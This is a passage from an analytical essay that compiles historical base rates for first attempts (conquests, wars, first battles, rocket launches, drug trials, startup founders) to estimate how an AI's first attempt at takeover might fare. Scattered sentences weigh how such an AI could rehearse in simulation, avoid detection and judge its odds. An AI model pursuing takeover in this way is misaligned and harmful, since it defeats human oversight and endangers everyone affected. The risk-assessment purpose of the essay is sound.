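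When an audience member asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He did not think they counted against his argument, because they never met an empire. Leaving them out makes sense if we want to know how small forces fare against empires. But a commander estimating his chances before setting out should include them, because he may not know whether he will meet an empire, just as Narváez didn't know when he landed that Florida had none.

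### What a fair count would need

The conquests of Mexico and Peru each show that a small group can gain control of a far larger society that it barely understands, at least when that society is divided and has never faced the newcomers' weapons.

Estimating how likely small forces are to win would take far more evidence. If we count Cortés and Pizarro as two successes against Kokotajlo's six to twelve failed parties, the success rate is between 14% and 25%. The rate is much higher if we count only attacks on the two great empires, and it also rises if we add the dozens of lesser conquerors who, Kokotajlo says, did well in the same period. The cases also aren't independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés.

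The known victories were also close. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521* quotes Hassig as finding "no shortage of plausible turning points", and the Aztecs could have wiped out the Spaniards several times. We can't tell from a single outcome whether Cortés had a 10% or a 60% chance.

A fair count would include every armed expedition that set out to take territory, whatever it found, and would define success in advance, for example as holding the main city ten years later. It would count Pizarro's three voyages separately and record how many local allies each commander had. The licences that the Spanish Crown issued to would-be conquerors are a good place to start because officials wrote them before anyone knew the outcome, though they leave out people who went without permission, as Cortés did.

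## How well do states do in the wars they start and the first battles they fight?

Scholars have listed nearly every large war between states since 1815, which nobody has done for the expeditions that sailed for the Americas. The states that started these wars won only about half of them, and only a third of those since 1945, even though a state that starts a war can choose its moment and usually has a trained army. Untested armies may do no better in their first battles, though the best-known study of such battles covers only the United States.

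### How often initiators win

In *Is War Rational?* (2005), Lindley and Schildkraut tried to measure how often governments misjudge their chances in war. They assumed that states start wars intending to win, so a loss means that someone miscalculated. They studied 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Initiators have 48 wins in one standard database and 39 in another, so Lindley and Schildkraut averaged the two.

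| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 only | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| Whole period | 79 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

A rate near one half isn't very surprising, since one side's win is the other's loss, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell. It fell partly because draws became more common. Even among wars with a clear winner, the share won by initiators fell from almost 80% in the period up to 1900 to about 45% after 1945.

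It's often hard to say who started a war. One of the databases names whichever state took the first military action, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. To avoid such results, Lindley and Schildkraut usually chose the state that wanted to change the existing order. But their list counts the Six-Day War of 1967 as a defeat for the states that started it, Egypt, Jordan and Syria, even though Israel struck first.

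To measure how often planned attacks work, it makes more sense to count whoever made the first large attack as the initiator. By that definition, initiators won between 50% and 62% of all the wars, depending on which database supplies the outcomes, and between 38% and 53% of those since 1900. The decline since the nineteenth century is still more than 20 percentage points.

An earlier study by Wang and Ray (1994) seems to contradict this decline. It looked only at wars involving great powers and found that initiators won 74% of them in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth. Lindley and Schildkraut found almost the same rate for the nineteenth century, but 43% for the twentieth.

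Draws could explain up to ten points of that gap. Lindley and Schildkraut count a draw as a failure to win, and their rate since 1900 rises to about 53% if we leave draws out. The choice of wars probably explains much of the rest. Great powers started only four of the 23 wars since 1945 on their list (the Soviet Union started one and China three), and they won three of the four. Smaller states started the other 19 and won at most five.

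Strength helped initiators, but less than one might expect. Lindley and Schildkraut measured strength by combining military spending, troop numbers, population and industry. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62% of their 38 wars. About half of the 30 initiators weaker than their targets also won, perhaps because a weak state attacks only when it sees an unusually good opportunity.

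Outside help for the target made a bigger difference. Initiators won only two of the nine wars in which other states joined the target's side after the fighting began. An AI takeover could face the same problem, because it would threaten many bystanders.

Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory*, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to win the wars they started between 1816 and 1982. One theory they tested is that elected leaders are more careful about starting wars because voters can remove them. Democracies also won more often when they were attacked, though that link was weaker, so careful choice may not be the whole explanation.

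### Why initiators misjudge their chances

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that, since 1648, states had won military victories in only about half of the wars they started and achieved their political goals in only about a quarter. He blames leaders more than circumstances. In a later book, *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025), he examined 88 wars and military interventions since 1945 and found miscalculation in nearly three quarters of them.

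A state can win a war militarily but fail politically, or the reverse. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* (2010) gives two examples. The United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, but then faced an insurgency that left it worse off. Egypt lost its 1973 war against Israel, but the war led to a peace treaty that returned the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. The lower figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to control a country, not just defeat its army.

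Initiators did worst in the biggest wars. Lebow identifies nine wars since 1648 that drew in most of the great powers, and the initiators lost eight of them. The exception was Prussia, which attacked Austria in 1740. In six of the nine, the initiator expected a short war against an isolated, weaker opponent, but other powers joined in. Austria made this mistake when it attacked Serbia in 1914.

Theorists who treat leaders as rational usually attribute such mistakes to a lack of information, since no government can be sure how strong or determined its enemy is. Lebow replies that leaders often had the information and ignored it. A leader who feels he has to act plays down the risks, asks his staff for reassurance and disregards warnings. Lebow and his colleagues found this pattern in the American decision to advance into North Korea in 1950 and in Argentina's decision to invade the Falkland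 Islands in 1982. He adds that leaders often plan only the first stage of a war and have no "Plan B".

The three-quarters figure may be too high, because it's easy to find a miscalculation once you know that an attack failed. Lindley and Schildkraut go further and treat every loss as a miscalculation by definition. But a leader who correctly judges that he has a 60% chance of winning will still lose four times in ten. We would like to know leaders' calibration, or how well their confidence matched how often they were right, but few of them write down their odds.

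If Lebow is even partly right, many of these leaders had relevant information and did not use it, which is a different problem from the one Reed describes. An AI that took unwelcome reports seriously might do better with the same information, mostly by not attacking when its chances were poor.

### How untested armies do in their first battles

These counts do not separate experienced armies from new ones. First battles come closer to testing how people perform without practice, because an army that has trained in peacetime has to fight a real enemy.

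*America's First Battles, 1775-1965* (Heller and Stofft, 1986) collects historians' studies of the US Army's first major battles in nine wars. It covers ten battles because it includes one against Japan and one against Germany in the Second World War. According to *America's Disastrous First Battles* (Demers, 2009), the concluding essay in Heller and Stofft counts five of the ten as defeats: Long Island (1776), Queenston Heights (1812), Bull Run (1861), Kasserine Pass (1943) and the first weeks of fighting in Korea (1950).

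At Queenston Heights, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, the Americans outnumbered their opponents six to one. But the general who was supposed to attack elsewhere at the same time refused to cooperate because he did not want to serve under a militia officer. The New York militia then refused to cross the river, saying they had no duty to fight on foreign soil.

The defeat at Kasserine Pass, in Tunisia, had more to do with training, though the Americans were also overconfident after a brief fight against French forces in Morocco. German tanks wiped out an experimental kind of American unit, the tank destroyer, in its first engagement. One American armoured division had spent months practising gunnery and small-unit tactics but had not learned to coordinate its tanks with infantry and aircraft. This is a problem for the idea that coup plotters succeed because they have practised the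 separate parts of a coup.

Other first battles suggest that an army can learn from someone else's experience. Before the American victory at Cantigny, France, in 1918, commanders changed their tactics to reflect what the Allies and Germans had learned. In *Military Unpreparedness and the Complexities of Landpower 1917-2010*, Crane, Scudieri and colleagues describe how Lieutenant Colonel Hal Moore prepared for Vietnam in 1965. On the ship he reread a book about France's war in Indochina, which covered the destruction of a French force in the area where he was going. He used its lessons in the battle of the Ia Drang valley, one of the five first battles that the Americans did not lose. But Moore had also fought in Korea, so we can't tell how much the reading helped.

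Ten battles are too few to give a reliable rate, and some of the opponents were also inexperienced. At Bull Run, both American armies were largely untested, so an inexperienced army would win either way. The battle counts as a defeat only because Heller and Stofft follow the Union army.

The first battle was also a poor predictor of who would win the war. The United States won three of the five wars that began with a defeat and fought the other two to something like a draw, but lost in Vietnam after a good start. It had the time and resources to recover from a bad first battle. For an undertaking that nobody can retry after a bad enough failure, the record of first battles is a better guide than the record of wars.

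### Kyiv, 2022

Russia's attempt to seize Kyiv in February 2022 failed even though the first step of its plan worked. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a report by the British defence institute RUSI, reconstructs the plan from Ukrainian military data. RUSI calls the report testimony rather than an academic study because it can't yet publish much of the evidence.

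Russia planned to complete its invasion of Ukraine within ten days and be ready to annex the country by August 2022. It would first deceive Ukraine into keeping its troops away from Kyiv. Missiles and aircraft would then strike military targets but spare the power stations and railways that the occupiers would need. Babel's *Russia planned only one military operation during the invasion* says that in the first days Russian troops tried to go around Ukrainian units and isolate them instead of fighting them.

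The last step was to take over the state. RUSI's *Russia’s vicious tactics in Ukraine serve only to further expose its weakness* (2022) cites captured orders that gave Russia's special services the main responsibility for eliminating Ukraine's political leaders. Special forces and airborne troops were to seize airfields, power stations, the central bank and parliament.

The deception largely succeeded and gave Russia a 12-to-1 advantage in forces north of Kyiv. The rest of the plan depended on the untested assumption that a fast enough attack would make the Ukrainian state collapse. According to Euromaidan Press, the planners apparently expected officials to flee or be captured. They also thought Ukraine could raise only 40,000 more troops, an estimate based on how quickly they expected to win and not on Ukraine's ability to mobilise. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting,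 which may have made these assumptions look safer than they were.

In this case there is some record of how confident the leaders were. A Russian state news agency accidentally published an announcement of victory on or before 28 February. CCW's *The First Phase of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a paper from an Oxford research centre, infers that Russia had meant to secure Kyiv in two days.

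But President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in the capital, and massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades blunted the advance. The secrecy that had made the deception possible also left the Russian units that had to carry out the plan unprepared. Even deputy chiefs of the General Staff had learned of the plan only a few days before the war, according to The Insider. RUSI considers the lack of any fallback plan the greatest weakness. The Russians withdrew from around Kyiv after about five weeks.

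Keeping a surprise attack secret limits how many people can rehearse the plan or point out a bad assumption.

Ukraine later made a similar mistake, although it was no longer inexperienced. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) report in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23* that its planners hoped a sudden armoured attack in 2023 would make Russian troops break, as they had near Kharkiv the year before. But the planners had not properly worked out how to cause another collapse, and the Russian line held.

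Ukraine had more success with a new kind of operation on 1 June 2025. Its security service smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in lorries, launched them near several air bases and hit long-range bombers on the ground. The plan depended on the lorries escaping notice, but not on anyone panicking or surrendering. It's hard to estimate the odds of success from such a case, because governments seldom reveal secret operations they abandoned or that went wrong early.

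### The Ardennes, 1940

Germany's attack on France in May 1940 also relied on an untested assumption about the enemy, but this one was right. The original plan sent the main attack through Belgium, where the Allies expected it. General Erich von Manstein proposed sending most of the tanks through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south, and on to the English Channel, which would trap the Allied armies in Belgium. Several senior generals thought the idea reckless, but Hitler adopted it in February 1940.

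On 10 May German forces invaded the Netherlands and Belgium, and most of the French and British armies moved forward to meet them. Meanwhile, the main tank force drove through the Ardennes on a few narrow roads. It began crossing the River Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the armies in Belgium. About 340,000 Allied soldiers escaped by sea from Dunkirk but left their equipment behind. France asked for an armistice in the sixth week.

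The plan assumed the tanks could get through the forest and across the Meuse before the French brought up enough troops to stop them. German generals had tried this only in war games, where they disagreed about how soon they could cross. If the French had reacted faster, they could have caught the tanks in long queues on the forest roads.

Crane and colleagues explain why the French were slow. France had some of the best tanks in Europe but scattered most of them throughout its army, while Germany concentrated its own in armoured divisions. French commanders had trained for carefully controlled battles in which troops advanced short distances and junior officers made few decisions. Once the Germans broke through, the French had no reserves in place to stop them.

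The German assumption rested on more evidence than the Russian one. German officers could study how the French army trained, and many had used tank divisions in Poland the year before. The Russian planners had to predict whether Ukraine's government and people would resist an invasion, which is harder to observe beforehand. But hindsight makes this difference look clearer than it was. If the French had held the Meuse and Zelensky had fled, historians might now call Manstein's plan more reckless than the Russian one.

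Even this victory did not win the war. Britain fought on, and Hitler attacked the Soviet Union a year later. Lindley and Schildkraut count the Second World War as a defeat for the state that started it.

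## How often do new scientific and engineering projects work the first time?

Scientific and engineering projects such as rocket tests and drug trials show how well people do on a first attempt when no enemy is trying to defeat them, unlike the German attack through the Ardennes or the Russian attack on Kyiv. Success rates for these projects vary much more than those for coups and wars. Almost every country's first nuclear test worked, and slightly more than half of new rockets succeed on their first flight, but only about 7% of the drug projects that reach human trials end in an approved treatment.

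### New rockets

In March 2025 a new rocket from the German company Isar Aerospace shut down after about 30 seconds and fell into the sea off Norway. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* compares the rocket with others introduced since 2010 and reports that 18 of 40 first flights failed (45%). Slingshot, which keeps a launch database, defines failure strictly. It counts the first flight of Europe's Ariane 6 as a failure, although that rocket reached orbit and released most of its satellites.

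Later flights failed less often. Seven of 26 second flights failed, and one of 18 third flights did. Part of this improvement comes from rockets dropping out of the count, since five of the 18 that failed the first time had not flown again. But engineers also learn from failure, and eight of the 13 rockets that flew again after a failed first flight succeeded on the second.

Experience with other rockets seems to help too. Twelve of the rockets on Slingshot's list came from private companies that had never tried to reach orbit before, and nine of those failed on their first flight. About a third of the others failed, and all five new models in China's state-built Long March family succeeded on their first flight. This supports the sceptics' claim that people succeed at new things partly because they have practised similar ones. But new companies also tend to have less money and to build small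 rockets. The Aerospace Corporation (2019) found small rockets less reliable than medium-sized ones across more than 800 launches.

First flights have not clearly become more reliable. In 2006 the online magazine The Space Review counted the first attempt to reach orbit by each family of rockets since Sputnik, and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. A later article in the magazine argued that the 1950s record is a poor guide to modern rockets, because engineers then barely knew how to build rockets. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* found that half of brand-new rockets since 1990 had failed on their first flight, but only three of the ten since 2000. Slingshot's more recent figure is 45%, which suggests that this improvement did not last, perhaps because so many start-ups have entered the business.

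Engineers have also been too optimistic. Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* reports that early flights failed much more often than NASA-style risk models predicted. These models typically describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed most of its faults.

### Missions to Mars

NASA's *25 Years of Continuous Robotic Mars Exploration* reports that 12 of the 26 attempts to reach Mars between 1960 and 1996 were at least partly successful (46%). Of the 20 missions it describes from Mars Global Surveyor (launched in late 1996) to the Perseverance rover (launched in 2020), 16 met the same standard (80%). That standard is generous, since two of the 16 lost their landers. Astronomy's *Mars missions* (2016) counts a mission as a success only if it reached its objective and returned significant data, and finds that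 fewer than half of 42 missions did so. About 24 of the 42 would count as successes by NASA's standard.

Countries' first missions to Mars show how much it helps if someone else has gone before. The Soviet Union lost all eight spacecraft it sent towards Mars in the 1960s. The first American one, Mariner 3, failed because a protective cover did not come off, and the first Japanese one, launched in 1998, ran short of fuel. But Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates all put their first Mars spacecraft into orbit, in 2003, 2014 and 2021. The Emirati engineers built theirs with American universities, and NASA's antennas helped track India's. These teams could draw on the experience of others, whereas nobody has experience of a takeover by AI.

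### First nuclear tests

Public histories record first nuclear tests by eight countries, from the United States in 1945 to North Korea in 2006. Seven clearly worked, in that they produced a substantial nuclear explosion, although foreign experts doubt the sizes that India and Pakistan announced. North Korea's explosion was far smaller than the country had told China to expect, and many experts consider it a partial failure.

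This record overstates how capable beginners were. Only the United States had to find out whether a bomb was possible. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that spies had supplied, and some of the scientists behind the first British test had worked on the American project. Governments also don't hold a test until their scientists are fairly confident, so the count leaves out countries that stopped before testing, such as Sweden, which chose to give up, and Iraq, whose programme ended after its defeat in 1991.

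### New drugs

Drug companies usually test a new drug on people in three phases. Phase I mainly checks whether it is safe, phase II looks for signs that it works, and phase III tests it on many more patients. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 projects between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug against one disease. The chance of getting through was 47% in phase I, 28% in phase II and 55% in phase III, and regulators approved 92% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying these rates gives a 6.7% chance of getting from the first human trial to approval. A similar analysis ten years earlier found a 10.4% chance.

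The rate is higher if we count drugs instead of projects, because a company may try one drug against several diseases, and the drug succeeds if it is approved for any of them. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports 274 approvals from 2,092 drugs at 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022, or about 13%.

Neither figure is specific to drugs with a new mechanism (a new way of acting on the body), which probably succeed less often. In Vivo's *Why Products Fail in Phase III* identifies a novel mechanism as the most important predictor of failure in the final trials. Many of the projects counted in the overall rate are also not very novel. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) found that about a quarter of the work in progress aims at 37 biological targets, and that the number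 of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year to around 30 in 2024.

In Vivo's *Know Thy R&D Enemy* reports that biologics (drugs made using living cells, such as antibodies) with a novel mechanism fail less often than ordinary chemical drugs with a familiar one.

Shih (2018) and colleagues at the drug company Vertex listed the combinations of mechanism and disease that companies had tried between 1996 and 2016. Of the 10,480 combinations that had a final result, 2,414 (23%) led to at least one drug that reached an application for approval. This is the success rate of ideas, not of first attempts, because several companies may have failed before one succeeded. But it also includes ideas that companies dropped before any human trial, which lowers the rate.

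| What people tried | Cases | What counted as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rockets (Slingshot) | 40 first flights since 2010 | A fully successful first flight | 55% |
| Early Mars missions (NASA) | 26 attempts, 1960–1996 | Full or partial success | 46% |
| Later Mars missions (NASA) | 20 missions launched 1996–2020 | Full or partial success | 80% |
| First nuclear tests (public histories) | 8 countries, 1945–2006 | A substantial nuclear explosion | 7 of 8 |
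| Drug projects (Chancellor) | 10,954 projects, 2014–2023 | Getting from phase I to approval for one disease | 6.7% |
| Drugs from large companies (Schuhmacher and colleagues) | 2,092 drugs, 2006–2022 | Getting from phase I to a first approval | 13% |
| Combinations of mechanism and disease (Shih) | 10,480 combinations, 1996–2016 | At least one drug reaching an application for approval | 23% |

### Why the rates differ so much

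One reason is that engineers can test some things piece by piece. Before the Saturn V carried anyone to the Moon, NASA fired its complete first stage on the ground. Soviet engineers, short of money and time, never did this with their own Moon rocket, the N1, although its first stage had 30 engines that had to work together. All four N1 launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed while the first stage was firing. The Saturn V reached orbit on all 13 of its launches.

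Good theory can replace some of this testing. Physicists were so sure of one of their two bomb designs in 1945 that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test. Nobody understands the human body that well. Shih suggests that some of the most repeated failures happened because drugs that worked in animals did not work in people. *Need for NAMs*, a review of 25 publications, found that between 80% and 91% of drugs had failed in human trials since the 1960s. *Six decades of evidence*, the reviewers' reply to a critic, attributes about 77% of the reported failures to biology. The critic had put more weight on economics and on how companies run their trials.

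The number of attempts people get also matters. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008 and reached orbit on the fourth flight, when the company was almost out of money. In drug development, the attempts are spread across many companies. Shih counted 49 completed projects that tried to treat hepatitis C by blocking the same viral enzyme. Only two succeeded, but they transformed the treatment of the disease. By 2016 companies had abandoned dozens of Alzheimer's projects aimed at a protein called amyloid. American regulators approved the first such drug in 2021, and the benefits so far have been modest.

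About half of coups succeed, a higher rate than for new drugs, even though plotters can test few parts of their plan, have no reliable theory of how others will react, and may get only one attempt. This suggests that their position inside the state largely makes up for these disadvantages.

### How much rehearsal lay behind the atomic bomb and the Moon landing

The first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, and the first crewed Moon landing, in July 1969, both succeeded on the first attempt, but the people responsible had already spent years finding and correcting mistakes.

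The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion. Its leaders paid for several methods of producing the bomb material in parallel because they did not know which would work. In 1944 measurements showed that one of the planned designs could not work, and scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised their work around another. That autumn the first large reactor stalled soon after it started, for a reason the physicists had not foreseen. It could run only because cautious engineers had left room for more fuel than the calculations required.

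Two months before the nuclear test, the team rehearsed by blowing up about 100 tons of ordinary explosive near the site. The scientists still disagreed about how large the nuclear explosion would be. In their betting pool, most of the well-known guesses were too low, and one physicist bet on zero.

NASA rehearsed almost every step of the Apollo Moon landing separately. Astronauts practised joining two spacecraft in orbit during the earlier Gemini programme, and robotic probes landed on the Moon to check that the surface would bear a spacecraft. Four crewed Apollo flights then tested the equipment. The last, Apollo 10, took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. A fire during one rehearsal, a practice countdown in 1967, killed three astronauts.

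A training exercise a few weeks before Apollo 11 may have saved the Moon landing. Trainers set off a computer alarm in a simulated descent, and the flight controllers called off the landing unnecessarily. They then wrote down which alarms they could safely ignore. When a similar alarm sounded during the real descent, they recognised it and told the crew to continue.

All this practice on the parts supports the sceptics, but NASA had no earlier Moon landings to learn from and had to create that practice itself. An AI might do the same, and could run some of its rehearsals on computers. However, physical rehearsals on this scale are hard to hide. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite the wartime government's efforts to keep it secret.

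### Failures that no test reproduced

NASA launched the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1992 and lost contact with it in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Engineers think a faulty valve let fuel and oxidiser vapours build up in the pipes, where they exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. Investigators criticised NASA for relying too much on equipment designed for satellites in Earth orbit, which had never had to wait so long before using their engines.

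The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses this case to explain why projects with only one try are difficult. Engineers could have tested the spacecraft in a centrifuge and a vacuum chamber, but neither test would have reproduced a slow leak over eleven months without gravity. They knew all the necessary physics but still did not foresee the problem.

The essay's other example from Mars is the Viking 1 lander, which arrived in 1976 and worked for six years. Its designers had made it possible to correct the software by radio from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the ageing battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. The essay concludes that a way of fixing mistakes does not help with a mistake that disables it.

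Viking 1 is weak evidence about first attempts, because it had far outlasted its planned mission when it failed. Mars Observer is better evidence, but four out of five later Mars missions succeeded despite the same difficulty. The essay is mainly a warning about humanity's first attempt to build a superintelligent AI safely. An AI attempting its first takeover would have the same problem, since it could not fully test its plan either.

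### Success that comes late and over budget

A project can work and still miss its plan. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg reports that nine out of ten very large projects go over budget, and that this has not improved in 70 years. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more than planned and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more, yet both are in use. *Why Mass Media Matter to Planning Research* (2013) reports that most large projects bring smaller benefits than their planners promised.

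Flyvbjerg later assembled a broader set of more than 16,000 projects, which he and Dan Gardner describe in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023). About 48% met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Solar farms were among the best performers, probably because crews install the same panel thousands of times and learn as they go. These figures reflect more than planning skill, since promoters sometimes deliberately set a budget too low to get a project approved.

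The James Webb Space Telescope shows that a late project can still work the first time. Early plans called for a 2007 launch at a cost of about $1 billion. NASA launched it in December 2021, after spending about $10 billion, and it unfolded in space without a serious fault. NASA could use the extra years for more testing because no opponent was using them to prepare a defence, whereas delay for the Russian forces outside Kyiv gave Ukraine time to mobilise.

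## How much worse do first-time founders do than experienced ones?

Scholars who count coups and wars rarely record whether the leader had tried before. The effect of experience is easier to study in company founders, because many start more than one company. In the best-known comparison, about 21% of first-time founders succeeded, compared with 22% of founders who had failed before and 30% of those who had succeeded before. First-time founders succeeded about a third less often than previously successful ones, but lack of practice may explain only a small part of that gap.

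### Founders with venture capital

These figures come from *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010), which covers 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies. Most of the founders joined their companies between 1986 and 2000. All the companies had raised venture capital, which is money from professional investors who buy shares in young companies they hope will grow fast. Gompers and colleagues counted a company as a success if by December 2007 it had gone public (sold shares on a stock exchange) or filed to do so. A founder who "failed" by this measure may still have sold the company at a profit. The results were similar when they also counted companies bought by another firm for more than $50 million as successes.

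The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for industry, year, location, the company's stage of development and the investors' experience. Without those adjustments, 25% of founders' first companies succeeded and 29% of their later ones. Lerner (2010), one of the four researchers, wrote in a blog post about the paper that the rates were 18% for first-time founders and 20% for founders who had previously failed, but the published version gives 21% and 22%.

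The main estimates count a company with four founders four times. First-timers look somewhat worse if each company counts only once:

| Founders' record | Counting each founder | Counting each company | Counting each company, and comparing those with the same investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had succeeded before | 30.3% | 30.7% | 28.9% |
| Had failed before | 21.8% | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| First-timers | 20.9% | 17.1% | 17.5% |

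By these estimates, first-timers' chances were between 31% and 44% lower than those of proven founders.

Investors had already chosen these founders, so the rates don't apply to someone who only has an idea for a company. The period also included the internet boom. Gompers and colleagues stopped at 2000 partly because companies took longer to go public afterwards.

### Skill, learning or reputation?

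Founders who have succeeded once may do better because they were more able from the start, or because they learned from the first company. Investors, customers and engineers may also favor founders who have succeeded before, which would help even those whose first success was luck. Which explanation is right matters here because an AI attempting something for the first time might have skill but would have no practice or record of success.

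If founding a company teaches people how to do it, founders who failed should improve too. Founders had a 25% chance of success with a later company, compared with 21% with their first, but almost all of this improvement came from founders who had already succeeded. Those who had failed were only one percentage point ahead of first-timers, which could be chance. Their lead grows to four points when each company counts once, but it shrinks to about one when the model compares companies with the same investor.

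The founders who failed may still have learned something. As a group they were probably less able than first-timers, who include all the people about to succeed, so they may have had to learn something just to do as well. But the paper's figures imply that only about 7% of founders whose first company failed started another one with venture capital by 2000, compared with 12% of those whose first company succeeded, and Gompers and colleagues suspect that investors screened out the worst. These two effects work in opposite directions, so the one-point gap between first-timers and founders who had failed is a poor measure of how much people learn from failing.

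Gompers and colleagues looked for skill by separating good timing from good management. They measured a founder's timing by how well other founders did in the same industry and year, and treated the rest of the founder's success as management, which also includes the quality of the idea. Timing made a large difference. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who chose a good industry and year for their first company tended to do so again, so timing seems to be partly a skill. But this pattern weakens after controlling for both the industry and the year of the later company, because the good choices were concentrated in a few internet and biotechnology booms.

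The evidence for reputation is less direct. Founders who timed their first company well also tended to beat their competitors with their next one, but founders who beat their competitors the first time were no better at timing their next one. If timing and management were the same talent, each would predict the other. Gompers and colleagues infer that well-timed founders earn a reputation that attracts better staff and more customers. That is plausible, but they had no data on whom the founders hired or sold to.

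They also tested two other explanations. One was that investors know more about founders who have succeeded, and so pick the best of them. But proven founders did no better than expected when an investor from their previous company backed them again. The other was that successful founders benefit from being rich. Rich founders would probably use their own money first and approach investors later, but repeat founders raised venture capital when their companies were younger.

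Gompers, Kovner and colleagues put more weight on skill in an early version of the paper, *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (2006). By 2010 they thought skill and reputation both played a part.

### Shops in Texas and small firms in Denmark

Most new businesses never raise venture capital. In *Serial Entrepreneurship*, Lafontaine and Shaw (2014) studied almost 2.3 million small retail businesses that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011, and measured success by how long each stayed open. About a quarter belonged to people who had opened a business before, and those businesses lasted longer. Experience still helped when Lafontaine and Shaw compared businesses with the same owner, which removes any difference in talent between owners.

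That comparison may overstate how much owners learn. Someone whose first shop does well has less reason to open another, so the first shops of repeat owners probably include many that closed quickly. Their later shops would then look better even if the owners had learned nothing. In Texas, about two thirds of the repeat openings came from people who were no longer running an earlier business.

*The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs* (Shaw and Sørensen, 2017) uses Danish records to compare people who opened several firms between 2001 and 2013 with people who opened only one. The repeat founders' firms had 67% higher sales on average. These firms also had more staff and capital, but they were still 39% more productive after adjusting for that.

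Repeat founders already had much of this advantage in their first firms. *Coming of Age* (Shaw and Sørensen, 2022) compares repeat founders' first and second firms with the firms of people who founded only one. The repeat founders' first firms sold over 50% more than the one-time founders' firms, and their second firms sold about two and a half times as much as the one-time founders' firms. Founding experience can't explain the lead of the first firms. These founders may have been more talented, or a lucky first firm may have given them the money and contacts to open a second.

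Most of the repeat founders (83%) kept their first firm open when they started the second. The other 17%, who closed the first one beforehand, are a better test of learning because their first firms sold slightly less than the one-time founders' firms. Their second firms sold about 80% more. Part of the increase came from extra staff and capital, since productivity rose less than sales. Also, founders who expected to do badly again probably didn't start a second firm.

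Even so, this is a much larger improvement than Gompers and colleagues found among founders who had failed. The two studies measure different things, but experience may also help more in ordinary businesses because the next attempt is less novel. A second hairdressing salon needs much the same skills as the first, whereas a second technology company may have an untested product and unfamiliar competitors.

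### How much related experience helps

A first-time founder usually has experience in some part of the work. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used American government records to study founders' ages and work histories. The founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new firms were 45 on average when they started. Founders who had already worked in the same industry were much more likely to succeed.

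Other kinds of related experience help less. In Denmark, founders who had previously been managers had about 10% higher sales than other founders with similar backgrounds. In Texas, experience with a different kind of shop helped a new business last longer, but less than experience with the same kind did. Restaurants were an exception, where experience with a different kind of business did not help.

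Founders can also benefit from other people's experience. In Gompers and colleagues' study, first-timers had a 21% chance of success with relatively experienced investors and 14% with less experienced ones. For founders who had failed before, the figures were 26% and 18%, so first-timers with experienced investors did better than those founders did with less experienced ones. The investors' experience made almost no difference for founders who had already succeeded. Experienced investors may advise first-timers well, introduce them to customers, or choose the more promising ones.

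Teaching seems to be a weaker substitute for experience. Shaw and Sørensen (2017) note that researchers running experiments with business training in developing countries have struggled to find large benefits. This fits Reed's view that reading about a task does little to help someone do it, although a training course covers far less than an AI system reads.

In the founder studies, first-timers raised money and built companies that went public at more than half the rate of people who had done it before. That would be unlikely if such ventures were nearly impossible without practice. But most of these first-timers probably had years of relevant work behind them, and their investors had often seen dozens of companies through the same stages. The 21% rate is for people who lacked one kind of experience, so we can't infer from it how someone who lacked every kind would do.

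### Founders can usually try again

A founder whose company fails normally loses money and several years of work. The owner of a Danish limited company is liable only for the legally required minimum capital. However, about 70% of Danish founders start as sole traders, who must pay the firm's debts themselves.

Many founders raise venture capital again after a first company that did not succeed. Gompers and colleagues identified 708 people who founded more than one venture-backed company, and about 63% of them had not succeeded the first time. On average, the second company came more than five years after the first.

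Founders can try again, which greatly improves their chances of succeeding at least once in a career. A founder with a 21% chance on the first try and a 22% chance on each later one would have about a 52% chance of at least one success in three tries, though few founders get three tries with venture capital.

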